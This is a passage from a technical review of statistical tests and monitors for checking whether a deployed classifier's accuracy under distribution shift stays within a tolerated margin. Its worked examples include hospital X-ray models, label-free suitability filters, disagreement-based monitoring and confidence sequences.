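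One general remedy is to set the margin on the worst results. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, gave 11 language models 901 socially sensitive prompts and had three models, two of them among the 11, score the answers for several kinds of harm. The researchers report each model's average score and its average over the worst 5% of prompts, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a higher average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.463 against 0.449) but a lower score on the worst 5% (3.50 against 3.78). Abhishek and colleagues propose admitting only models whose worst-5% score is below a fixed limit, whatever their average.

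Their data support this less strongly than their abstract suggests. Apart from that one reversal, both measures rank the 11 models in the same order, so an evaluator using the average would have chosen much the same models. The worst 5% is only about 45 prompts, and the confidence intervals of some neighbouring models overlap. The stronger reason to use a tail measure is that a change to a model could make its worst answers much worse without moving the average, a possibility that comparing 11 different models does not test.

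### D-SOS: testing for more bad cases

*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) also focuses on the bad end of a distribution. Its method, D-SOS, tests whether a new sample contains more outliers than a reference sample. The null hypothesis is that the new sample is "not substantively worse", rather than the usual one, that the two distributions are equal.

The user first chooses an outlier score, which must be higher for worse cases. It could be the size of the model's error, the model's uncertainty, or how isolated a case is from the rest of the data. The method then computes each sample's contamination rate, which is the share of its cases that score above a given threshold. Plotting one sample's rate against the other's at every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The ordinary area under that curve is the probability that a random new case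 scores higher than a random reference case, which is 0.5 if the distributions are the same.

D-SOS weights the area so that high thresholds count more. The weight is the square of the share of reference cases below the threshold, so it is 0.25 at the reference median and 0.81 at the 90th percentile. The weighted area equals a simple average over the new cases, where a case that scores higher than a share u of the reference cases contributes u³/3. A case at the reference median contributes about 0.04, and an extreme outlier contributes about 0.33. If nothing has changed, the average is 1/12, or about 0.083.

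To get a P value, the method shuffles the cases between the two samples up to 1,000 times, recalculates the area each time, and counts how often the shuffled area is at least as large as the real one. The test is one-sided, so it does not flag a new sample for having fewer outliers.

The tolerance in D-SOS comes from the choice of score and the low weight on ordinary cases, which let many harmless changes pass, rather than from an explicit margin. But shuffling simulates two samples with no difference between them, so the test still checks whether the weighted area exceeds 1/12 by more than chance would explain. If 1% of new cases were extreme outliers and the rest were unchanged, the expected area would rise by 0.0025. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the standard error is 0.0042 and the test would detect the change about 15% of the time. With 100,000 in each, it would almost always detect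 the change, even if the user could accept 1% of such cases, as in the million-scan example. To avoid that, the user would have to set a tolerated increase in the area and test against 1/12 plus that amount, which simple shuffling does not do.

### Almost stochastic dominance

Another family of tests compares two methods' whole distributions of scores. One method stochastically dominates another if its scores are at least as good at every level, from worst to best. Real results rarely meet this standard. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in *deep-significance*, give the example of two training methods, Adam and RMSprop, for a model that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. Over thousands of training runs with different settings, Adam had the higher mean accuracy (92.2% against 91.9%), and its worst run was better than RMSprop's. Neither method dominates, because RMSprop had the higher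 median (93.5% against 93.2%) and the better best run.

Almost stochastic dominance, which Leshno and Levy introduced in 2002, allows a limited violation. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) describes the size of the violation as a number between 0 and 1, where small values mean that the two distributions are close to being ordered. Ulmer and colleagues calculate it from the gap between the two methods at each quantile t:

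violation ratio = (sum of squared gaps where A is worse than B) ÷ (sum of all squared gaps)

Strictly, these are integrals over t from 0 to 1. Suppose A scores 1 point higher than B over the top 90% of the distribution and 2 points lower over the bottom 10%. The violation is 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, the total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 1² = 1.3, and the ratio is 0.31. If A instead scores 3 points lower over the bottom 10%, the ratio rises to 0.5.

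The null hypothesis is that the ratio is at least some threshold, and the test rejects it only if an upper confidence bound on the ratio is below that threshold. As in a non-inferiority test, the burden of proof is on whoever claims that A is good enough. Ulmer and colleagues found in simulations that a threshold of 0.2 gave an acceptable balance of errors, although the test missed real differences more often than competing tests did. They did not consider users' needs when choosing the threshold.

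This tolerance also differs from a margin because it applies to a ratio with no units, which stays the same if every gap is multiplied by ten. If A is worse than B by 0.01 points at every quantile, the ratio is 1 and A fails, though no user would notice the loss. For two identical distributions, the ratio is zero divided by zero. The test is therefore suited to showing that one method is better almost everywhere, but not to showing that a replacement is not much worse. Adding the margin to each of the replacement's scores before the comparison would be one way to adapt it.

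*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) applies dominance tests to language models and also compares integrated quantiles, which add up the scores from the worst one upwards. This extends the tail measure above, because it is equivalent to comparing the average of the worst 1%, the worst 5% and every other share. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) uses dominance in training to constrain the whole distribution of harm scores instead of their average. The resulting models gave safe responses more often than models trained with the average constraint.

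### From a tolerated loss to a tolerated shift

A margin on performance also implies a limit on how much the data can change. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define a model's stability as the size of the smallest shift that raises its average loss to a level y that the user will not accept:

stability = the smallest D(Q‖P) for which the average loss under Q is at least y

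P is the source distribution, Q is any possible target distribution, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. D is the average, over cases drawn from Q, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each case is under Q as under P. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For a classifier with a 10% error rate, the smallest shift that reaches 12% makes every misclassified case 1.2 times as common and every correctly classified case 0.978 times as common. Its divergence is

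0.12 × ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.90) = 0.0021 nats

On average, an observer would need to see about 1,400 labelled cases from the shifted distribution before the evidence favoured the shift by 20 to 1. The table gives other examples.

| Current error rate | Error rate to reach | Smallest divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.0021 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.012 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.0019 |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.020 |

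On this measure, doubling a rate of 0.5% is about as large a shift as going from 10% to 12%. The arcsine frontier nearly agrees with this measure, since the rises it allows in the earlier table all correspond to between 0.0021 and 0.0023 nats.

When each case is either right or wrong, the divergence depends only on the two error rates, so any two classifiers with a 10% error rate are equally stable. To tell them apart, Namkoong and colleagues choose a few variables that might shift, estimate the error rate for each combination of their values, and ask how far the mix of combinations would have to change. They tested this on a US health survey, with three models that used 2015 data to predict whether a low-income person had recently visited a doctor.

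| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Stability (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.9% | 0.64 |
| Random forest | 15.3% | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 15.0% | 0.97 |

LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, had the lowest error rate but was the least stable. Its accuracy fell substantially on data from later years, while the other two models stayed about as accurate as before. It had relied heavily on the number of home visits by health workers, which changed a lot over time.

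The example supports using stability to spot a fragile model, but the numbers are a rough guide. The random forest's stability was much closer to LightGBM's than to logistic regression's, yet the random forest did about as well as logistic regression in later years. The error rate defined as unacceptable was also 44%, about three times the current rate. LightGBM still ranked last when that limit was lowered to 28%, but even 28% is nearly double LightGBM's error rate and far beyond a margin of a few points.

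Large permitted losses also make stability harder to estimate. The estimate depends on an average of exp(λ × loss), where λ grows with y, so for a large y a few extreme losses dominate the average and the sample may contain none of them. Namkoong and colleagues prove how much this costs for losses that have no upper limit and whose tails resemble a gamma distribution with shape k and decay rate σ. The error of the best possible estimate shrinks with the sample size n roughly as

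n^(−1/2) if σy is below 2k, and n^(−k/(σy)) if it is above

With k = 0.8 and σ = 1, the amount of data needed to halve the error changes at y = 1.6. Below that, halving the error takes four times as much data. At y = 3.2, it takes 16 times as much, and no method can avoid this. The theorem does not cover right-or-wrong scoring, where the loss can't exceed 1.

A practical advantage of stability is that users can usually say what loss they would accept. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes it as more intuitive than fixing the size of the shift and calculating the worst loss. However, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the target contains any kind of case that the source lacks, such as images from a new type of scanner. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) use a measure based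 on the cost of moving data points, which covers corrupted data as well as changes in the mix of cases.

### Finding the worst subpopulation

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) describes a method in which the user sets the size of the shift as a share of the population. The method then finds the subpopulation of that size on which the model performs worst. The user also specifies which variables may shift and which must keep their distribution. Without that restriction, a search for the worst change in how doctors order tests might just return the oldest patients.

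The method first fits a model that predicts the loss from the chosen variables. Then, for each combination of values of the fixed variables, it finds the cut-off above which the required share of cases has the highest predicted loss. It averages the loss over the cases whose predicted loss is above these cut-offs and corrects the average for errors in the fitted models. It uses different parts of the data for fitting and averaging.

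Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using data from 10,000 emergency patients at one hospital. They let the rate at which doctors ordered a laboratory test vary while holding demographics and disease status fixed. That rate was 11% at this hospital and 23% at a second one. Among the 39% of the first hospital's patients on whom the model performed worst, the rate was also 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on that group roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital and was slightly below its original accuracy.

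This is a useful check, but it compares only two hospitals, which are in the same network and have similar patients. The estimate is also for the worst case, so a close match means the real change happened to be about as bad as a change of that size could be. At other hospitals, the model might perform better than estimated.

To apply a margin, an evaluator can repeat the calculation for smaller and smaller shares and note where the loss first exceeds the margin. Estimating the loss for small shares takes much more data, and the fitted models may smooth over a small region of high loss, making the result too optimistic. The method also can't assess situations missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of events that happen in intensive care but never in an emergency department.

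### Whether the shift is likely

Neither method measures how probable a shift is. A stability of 0.002 nats means that some shift of that size would raise the error rate from 10% to 12%. That shift makes exactly the cases the model gets wrong more common, which most real shifts don't do. A hospital's patients could change by far more than 0.002 nats without any loss of accuracy, as the harmless radio environments did in the comparison of drift detectors. A hospital can also double its test-ordering rate with one change of policy, even if the resulting divergence is large.

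Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the debate over smoking and lung cancer. Researchers calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the link, then used their knowledge of biology to judge that no cause that strong was realistic. For a classifier, comparable knowledge could come from measuring how far the same variables shifted between past years or between existing hospitals. If they have never shifted by even half the amount needed to exceed the margin, the hospital has some reason for confidence, at least until it changes its scanners or starts admitting a different kind of patient.

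## Judging suitability when the new data have no labels

All the non-inferiority tests described so far require knowing which of the model's answers on the new data are right. The new hospital can collect 10,000 chest X-rays in a few weeks, but labeling them takes longer because radiologists have to read each one, and some diagnoses take months to confirm. The classifier has already produced an answer and confidence scores for every scan.

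In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues use those numbers to run a non-inferiority test without any labels from the new hospital. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a similar test for labeled data, which makes a one-sided comparison with performance before deployment and sets a limit on the loss in advance. The suitability filter also sets such a limit, but it uses estimated accuracy instead of measured accuracy.

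### From model outputs to a verdict

The filter needs three datasets. The first is labelled data from the source distribution, used to fit the filter. The second is labelled test data from the same distribution, which serves as the reference. The third is the unlabelled user data, here the scans from the new hospital.

For each case, a classifier gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The filter calculates 12 signals from these numbers, including the highest probability, the gap between the two highest logits, and the entropy, which is large when the probability is spread over many answers. An evaluator can calculate the signals for any classifier that outputs logits, without retraining it. Some of the signals overlap, and two are the same quantity with opposite signs.

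A logistic regression then turns the signals s₁ to s₁₂ into an estimated probability that the classifier's answer is correct:

estimated correctness = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w₁₂s₁₂)))

The evaluator chooses the weights w using the first labelled dataset, where they know which of the model's answers were right. A scan whose signals resemble those of past correct answers might score 0.97, and a doubtful one 0.55.

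Next, the evaluator averages the estimated correctness over the test data and over the user data. The test data have labels, so their true accuracy is known, but the filter uses the estimate for both datasets so that any error common to the two averages cancels out. The estimated loss d̂ is the test average minus the user average, and its standard error depends on how much the estimates vary within each dataset:

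SE = √(s²_test / n_test + s²_user / n_user)

Here s is the standard deviation of the estimated correctness and n is the number of cases. The last step is a one-sided Welch test, a version of the t-test that allows the two datasets to have different variances. In large samples at α = 0.05, it rejects the null hypothesis of an excessive loss if d̂ + 1.645 × SE ≤ m, the same pass rule as before. The filter returns SUITABLE if the test rejects this hypothesis and INCONCLUSIVE if it does not, but never returns "unsuitable".

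The filter can look more precise than a test with labels. Suppose the estimated correctness has a standard deviation of 0.15 at both hospitals. With 1,000 scans from each, the standard error is 0.67 points, half the 1.34 points for labelled scans at 90% accuracy. The difference arises because each labelled answer counts as either 0 or 1, while the estimates are mostly close to 0.9. With a 2-point margin, a classifier that loses no accuracy would pass 91% of the time, compared with 44% if radiologists labelled every scan. This extra power depends on the estimates being right at the new hospital, where nobody has checked them.

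### When the filter overestimates accuracy

Correctness estimates are calibrated if they match the actual rate of correct answers, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers with an estimate of 0.9 are right. The logistic regression learns how the signals relate to correctness at the original hospital. If the new hospital's scanner produces images that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence, the signals will resemble those for correct answers and the estimates will be too high.

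This happened in Pouget and colleagues' own experiments with the filter. Across 6,300 runs on satellite images, the error in estimated accuracy was centred on zero for the test data, but the filter often overestimated accuracy on the user data. Other methods also perform poorly under natural shifts. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared ten algorithms for predicting performance on shifted data across 29 datasets. The algorithms worked on images with synthetic corruptions, which most earlier studies had used, but did not work well under varied natural shifts.

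More unlabelled data does not help when the filter underestimates the loss, and can make a test more likely to approve an unsuitable classifier. Suppose the classifier's accuracy falls 4 points, from 90% to 86%, but the filter estimates a loss of only 1 point. The table shows how often each test would approve the classifier with a 2-point margin and α = 0.05.

| Scans per hospital | Approved by the filter | Approved by a test with labels |
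|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | almost never |

As the sample grows, the standard error shrinks and the estimated loss converges to 1 point, which is the wrong figure. The 5% limit on wrong approvals therefore applies to the estimated loss, and it holds for the true loss only if the calibration errors cancel.

### Correcting the margin

If the evaluator knows how far off the estimates are, the margin can absorb the error. Let A be true accuracy and Δ the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy, so that a positive Δ is an overestimate. The two averages in the test are then A_test + Δ_test and A_user + Δ_user, and the estimated loss is

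(A_test + Δ_test) − (A_user + Δ_user) = d + Δ_test − Δ_user

The hospital wants to know whether d ≤ m. Adding Δ_test − Δ_user to both sides gives the equivalent condition for the estimated loss:

estimated loss ≤ m′, where m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_user

In the example above, suppose the filter estimates accuracy as 90.5% at the original hospital, where the true figure is 90%, and as 89.5% at the new one, where the true figure is 86%. Then Δ_test is 0.5 points, Δ_user is 3.5 points, and m′ = 2 + 0.5 − 3.5 = −1. To pass, the classifier would have to appear at least 1 point more accurate at the new hospital than at the original, plus the usual allowance for sampling error. It appears 1 point less accurate, so with 10,000 scans from each hospital, the result changes from SUITABLE to INCONCLUSIVE.

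*Suitability Filter* defines the error with opposite signs in Definition 4.1 and Lemma 4.3, so anyone implementing the correction should derive the sign again. In this example, the wrong sign would give a corrected margin of 5 points instead of −1, and the correction would make a wrong approval more likely.

The harder problem is finding Δ_user, which requires the true accuracy on the user data. The hospital could have radiologists label a random sample of 200 scans and compare the estimates with the results. If the estimates explain a quarter of the variation in whether answers are right, the standard error of Δ_user is

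√[0.75 × A_user(1 − A_user) / 200]

For a classifier with 60% accuracy, typical of the satellite experiments, this is 3.0 points. For the X-ray classifier, with 88% accuracy, it is 2.0 points, as large as the whole margin.

The Welch test does not account for this uncertainty because it treats m′ as a known number. Suppose the X-ray classifier's true loss is exactly 2 points, so it should have a 5% chance of approval. With 200 labelled scans for the correction and 1,000 unlabelled scans from each hospital, the actual chance is about 30%. With 10,000 unlabelled scans from each, it rises to 43%, because the allowance for sampling error shrinks while the error in the correction stays the same.

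Adding the two variances before taking the square root makes the confidence bound cover both errors. The test is then valid again, but much harder to pass. With a combined standard error of about 2 points, the classifier would need an estimated gain of 1.3 points after correction.

The label-free method then reduces the number of labels needed, an approach statisticians call prediction-powered inference. If accuracy at the original hospital is known almost exactly and unlabelled scans are unlimited, the test needs about 1,040 labelled scans from the new hospital to have 80% power for a classifier with no true loss, compared with 1,390 for a test that uses labels alone. Saving a quarter of the radiologists' work is worthwhile, but it's far less than the filter appears to save when nobody checks its estimates.

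An evaluator may also want to know whether an accuracy estimate made from few labels is good enough to use. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026) tests whether such estimates are within a tolerance of the truth, with a setting δ that controls how strict the tolerance is. When the method was used to compare two estimators, both failed at almost every labelling budget with δ = 0, and both passed from the start with δ = 0.05. With δ = 0.0078, which the method chose automatically, the test distinguished between them and rejected one for systematic bias by the time it had used 35 labels. This is useful for ranking estimators, but the algorithm chose that value because it discriminates between them. A hospital with a 2-point margin therefore cannot conclude from a pass that the estimate is accurate enough for its decision.

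### What the experiments tested

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three datasets from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for shifts that occur in practice. In FMoW, a model classifies satellite images into 62 types of building or land use, and the shifts are between years and regions. In RxRx1, a model identifies which of 1,139 genetic treatments a group of cells received, and the shifts are between batches of laboratory experiments. In CivilComments, a model labels online comments as toxic or not, and the comments are grouped by the identities they mention, such as "female" or "Muslim".

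On FMoW groups from the same distribution as the training images, the filter made the right decision 81.8% of the time. At α = 0.05, it wrongly approved 2.7% of unsuitable groups, with a 95% interval of ±3.3 points based on three trained models. It therefore refused a suitable group in at least 15% of all its decisions, and these refusals made up most of its mistakes.

The filter's performance depended on which signals it used. A filter based only on the standard deviation of the logits wrongly approved 17% of unsuitable groups, and one based only on their mean wrongly approved 11%. Both signals gave poorly calibrated estimates even without a shift. A filter based only on the highest probability had a wrong approval rate of 0.8%, but only 67.9% of its decisions were right.

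Pouget and colleagues report that, in more than 29,000 runs on FMoW, the filter never approved a group on which accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. However, the runs are far from independent. They recombine three versions of one classifier and 46 groups of images, many of which overlap (Europe in 2014 is part of both "Europe" and "2014"). The evidence is still encouraging, since the shifts were real and accuracy on these groups ranged from 34% to 68%.

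All these results use a margin of zero, meaning that the filter checked whether the classifier did at least as well on the user data as on the test data. The 3-point figure describes the filter's mistakes on that check. It does not show that a hospital with a 3-point margin would be safe.

A margin of zero probably also makes the filter look better than a larger margin would. Pouget and colleagues found that the filter's overestimate of accuracy tended to grow as accuracy fell, but by less than the fall itself. If, for example, the filter overestimates accuracy by 0.4 points for every point lost, it registers only 60% of any loss. With a margin of zero, this does no harm in large samples, because any real loss still appears as a loss. With a margin of 2 points, the filter would approve true losses of up to 3.3 points, and with a margin of 5 points, up to 8.3.

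In the one experiment with a non-zero margin, Pouget and colleagues used a 5-point margin with European satellite images as the reference. They found that poor calibration on the shifted data raised the rate of wrong approvals. Calibrating the estimates on the user data brought them closer to the actual accuracy, but this requires labels, which the filter is meant to do without.

They suggest choosing a suitable margin to reduce the risk. A stricter margin would help, but the hospital should record the loss it can accept separately from the amount it deducts for estimation error.

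According to its introduction, the preprint includes systematic comparisons of margins and significance levels, but its appendix uses a non-zero margin only in that experiment and varies the significance level only through curves that summarise performance over all levels. An evaluator who wants to use a 2- or 5-point margin would first have to test the filter at that margin on labelled past data.

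### What the filter can miss

The method assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. If a new guideline requires radiologists to report small nodules that they used to ignore, the classifier may get many more scans wrong while its outputs stay the same. No test based only on unlabelled scans and the model's outputs could detect this.

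The calibration may fail even under covariate shift, as with the unfamiliar scanner. The 12 signals summarize the classifier's output, and two kinds of scan can produce the same signals but different error rates.

The filter also compares average accuracy, which can hide a loss in one group of patients. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes chest X-ray models that had improved overall but did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disorders of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the area around the heart). A hospital could run the filter separately on any group it can identify without a diagnosis, such as older patients, but not on patients with a pleural condition, because finding them is part of the classifier's task.

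Finally, the method assumes users are honest. A department that wants approval could submit only its clearest scans, which would raise the average estimated correctness. If the people who supply the data benefit from a pass, someone else should choose the sample.

### Disagreement between models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes another label-free approach, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which uses disagreement between models. Many slightly different models can fit the source data about equally well. If they also agree on the new data, the deployed model's answers there are probably as reliable as before. If they disagree, the source data did not determine how to handle the new cases, and the deployed model may be wrong.

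To avoid training thousands of models, D3M gives the network a final layer that represents a probability distribution over logits. Drawing at random from this distribution produces alternative sets of answers. The method then works as follows:

1. Take a random batch of source cases that were not used for training, and draw 5,000 alternative sets of answers. For each set, calculate the share of cases on which it disagrees with the deployed model, and record the highest share.
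2. Repeat this for 1,000 batches to see how high the maximum normally gets.
3. Calculate the same maximum for a batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if it reaches the top α of the source values.

Suppose the maximum is 30% or more in only a tenth of the source batches. With α = 0.10, a new batch with a maximum of 36% would set off the alarm. Step 3 needs neither labels nor the training data, which matters to hospitals that cannot share patient records with the site running the monitor.

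Nguyen, Shui and colleagues define deterioration as any increase in the error rate, so the margin m in this procedure is zero, and a hospital that would accept a loss of 2 points cannot set it to that value. They use two other tolerances. The theory counts disagreement only from alternative models whose error rate on the source is at most ε, and α, which they call a "tolerance factor", sets how many false alarms the user will accept when nothing has changed.

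D3M also differs from the suitability filter in that it tests for harm rather than non-inferiority. The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm at α = 0.10 on three shifts known to reduce accuracy, for different numbers of new cases.

| Shift | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease diagnosis, patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1, a new set of everyday photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
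| Camelyon17, tissue images from another hospital | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

D3M almost always detected the shift with 200 cases, but missed it three times out of four with 20 heart patients, so the lack of an alarm in that small sample would have been weak evidence that the data had not shifted. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart patients. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and extra training after deployment, detected the shift more often than D3M with 50 heart patients (82% of the time).

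These rates are probably optimistic. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues repeated the procedure until they had ten runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on source data, and counted only those. A hospital could do the same, since it has source data. But they also chose the method's settings partly because those settings gave a high detection rate on the shifted data. A hospital could not do that before knowing what shift it would face.

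The theory gives less reassurance about false alarms than it seems to. If the deployed model's error rate rises and the correct answers have not changed, a model that is always right will disagree with it more often than before. But more disagreement need not mean more error, because other models can become less reliable on new cases while the deployed one stays accurate. A lemma in the paper is meant to give conditions under which more disagreement does imply more error. It requires the share of cases on which two models disagree to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is a limit on how much the probability of any set of cases can change between source and target. The cases on which the two models disagree are one such set, so their share can rise by at most κ, and no real shift can satisfy the condition.

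The monitor can also miss changes. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues prove that if the alternative models can disagree with the deployed model as much on the source data as on the new data, the chance of an alarm stays around α, however many cases the monitor processes. Their sample-size guarantee applies only when disagreement can rise by more than twice the deployed model's error rate. For the X-ray classifier, which has a 10% error rate, that means a rise of more than 20 percentage points, but the hospital would want to know about much smaller changes.

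The best evidence on false alarms comes from a test of D3M on a model that predicts death within 14 days, using records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. The model's accuracy changed little over successive half-years, and D3M raised few alarms. When the researchers trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85, performance fell, and D3M detected this about as well as the best alternatives. The researchers classed the change over the half-years as "non-deteriorating" because the drop was small, although their definition counts any increase in error as deterioration. In practice they were applying a margin, but they did not state its size.

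A hospital could give D3M an explicit margin by calculating the disagreement for past batches with known accuracy and setting the alarm at the level that corresponded to a 2-point loss. It would need enough labelled batches to measure losses that small, and the relationship between disagreement and accuracy might not hold for a new kind of shift. A simpler option is to have radiologists label a random sample of recent scans after each alarm, then run an ordinary non-inferiority test on the results. Also labelling some scans at regular intervals would catch losses that raise no alarm, such as those caused by the new guideline on nodules.

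## Monitoring a deployed model against a tolerance

Suppose radiologists at the new hospital label 50 scans a day, and each evening an evaluator checks the X-ray classifier's loss against the 2-point margin. If the evaluator repeats an ordinary harm-detection test each time, the chance of at least one false alarm will rise far above α.

### Why daily tests raise false alarms

This example assumes for now that the hospital knows the classifier's original accuracy exactly and that the true loss equals the margin. If the evaluator tests each day's scans separately at α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30% after a week and 79% after 30 days. Pooling all the scans so far slows this increase, because each test shares most of its data with the one before, but ten equally spaced tests of the accumulating scans still give a false alarm about 17% of the time. The observed loss fluctuates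 around the true loss as scans arrive, and each test is another chance for it to be more than 1.645 standard errors too high. If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain to occur eventually.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulated surveys in which the true effect was zero. Checking ordinary P values after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, severely inflated the false positive rate, while a method designed for repeated checks kept it below 5%. *The Cost of Adaptivity* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which a monitor tracked a classifier's error rate on many slices of the data and followed whichever slice looked worst. An ordinary confidence bound gave a false alarm in all 200 runs before any real degradation began, though some of those alarms came from picking the worst slice rather than from checking repeatedly.

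The evaluator could divide α among the tests. For a year of daily tests, each would get 0.05/365, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 to 3.64. This keeps the false alarm rate below 5%, but it ignores the overlap between the tests and uses up α after a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried schedules that can continue indefinitely because each test gets a smaller share of α than the last. The resulting bounds were looser than those from a confidence sequence at every sample size they considered.

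### What a confidence sequence guarantees

The guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval holds only at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value (*Design-Based Confidence Sequences*, 2022). Its guarantee still holds if the evaluator checks the results after every scan and stops whenever they seem clear. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) traces the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) applied similar reasoning to A/B tests, whose users often watch the results as they come in.

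One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets that the classifier's error rate is above some limit. Take a limit of 12%, which is the original 10% plus the margin. The gambler starts with 1 unit and multiplies it by 1.44 after each wrong answer and by 0.94 after each right one. If the error rate is exactly 12%, the average multiplier is

0.12 × 1.44 + 0.88 × 0.94 = 1

so the game is fair. A result called Ville's inequality says that the chance of such a gambler ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. An alarm at 20 units therefore has a lifetime false alarm rate of at most 5%. If the error rate is really 20%, the gambler gets there after about 130 scans on average. To turn the game into a lower confidence bound, the evaluator imagines one gambler for every possible limit and takes the lowest limit whose gambler has not yet reached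 20 units.

The guarantee makes a betting monitor less sensitive to error rates just above the limit. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, measured this on simulated streams of questions with an error limit of 10%. They compared a betting monitor with two classical change detectors, which they set to detect the specific raised error rate and tuned to a 5% false alarm rate over 5,000 questions. When the error rate rose only to 12.3%, the classical detectors caught the rise 92% to 94% of the time and the betting monitor 60%. For rises to 14.6% or more, all three caught nearly every case. But when the detectors ran for 20,000 questions without retuning, the classical ones gave false alarms in 19% to 27% of streams, compared with 3.6% for the betting monitor. A hospital rarely knows how long it will use a classifier or how badly the classifier might fail, so the betting monitor's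 weakness near the limit is usually worth accepting.

### Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm

In practice, the hospital doesn't know the original accuracy exactly either. Podkopaev and Ramdas handle both uncertainties by splitting the total false alarm rate δ into a part for the source, δ_S, and a part for the target, δ_T, usually half each. The monitor then works as follows:

1. Before deployment, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the source risk, which is too low with probability at most δ_S. An ordinary bound is enough, because the source sample is fixed.
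2. After each new labelled case or batch, update a lower bound L on the target risk. This one comes from a confidence sequence, so the chance that it is ever too high is at most δ_T.
3. Raise the alarm when L > U + m.

If the true loss is within the margin, L can exceed U + m only if at least one bound is wrong. The chance of that is at most δ_S + δ_T, no matter how often the evaluator checks.

For a relative margin, the alarm condition becomes L > (1 + m) × U, so m = 0.2 allows the error rate to rise by a fifth. The evaluator can also compare L with a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the source, such as an error rate of 20%.

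Podkopaev and Ramdas fed altered images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones, with a margin of 10 percentage points. The only alteration that consistently set off the alarm was moving the digits within the image, arguably the mildest change they tried to a human eye. In another experiment, they added fog to everyday photographs and set a margin of 5 points on how often the model's set of candidate answers missed the right one. Only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. A margin is meant to produce decisions like these, but they depend on having correct labels for the new data.

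### How source uncertainty widens the tolerance

The alarm compares the target with U, not with the true source risk, and U can be well above it. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each loss lies between 0 and 1, gives an allowance of

√[ ln(1/δ_S) / (2n) ]

With 1,000 source cases and δ_S = 0.025, the allowance is 4.3 points. The classifier got 10% of its source scans wrong, so the alarm line is 10 + 4.3 + 2 = 16.3%. The hospital chose a tolerance of 2 points, but the monitor effectively uses 6.3. With a relative margin of 0.2, the line would be 17.2%, because the margin multiplies the allowance as well as the source error.

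Bounds that adapt to the variance of the losses are tighter. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, these bounds reduced the allowance to about 2.5 points with the same 1,000 cases. The table shows roughly how many labelled scans the monitor would need before raising an alarm, assuming δ_T = 0.025 and a gambler who chooses the best possible stake.

| Allowance for source uncertainty | Alarm line | Scans needed if true error rate is 20% | Scans needed if true error rate is 15% |
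|---|---|---|---|
| None (source risk known) | 12% | 140 | 920 |
| 2.5 points | 14.5% | 330 | 37,000 |
| 4.3 points | 16.3% | 780 | Probably never |

A rise from 10% to 15% is two and a half times the margin, but with the Hoeffding bound the chance of ever detecting it is at most 2.5%. Collecting more scans after deployment would not help. The developers would need about 74,000 source cases to reduce the allowance to half a point with Hoeffding's inequality.

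Reducing m to compensate would lower the alarm line but give up the guarantee at the margin the hospital chose. A larger source sample or a tighter bound is better. If neither is possible, a fixed limit on the error rate avoids the problem.

### When the failure comes late

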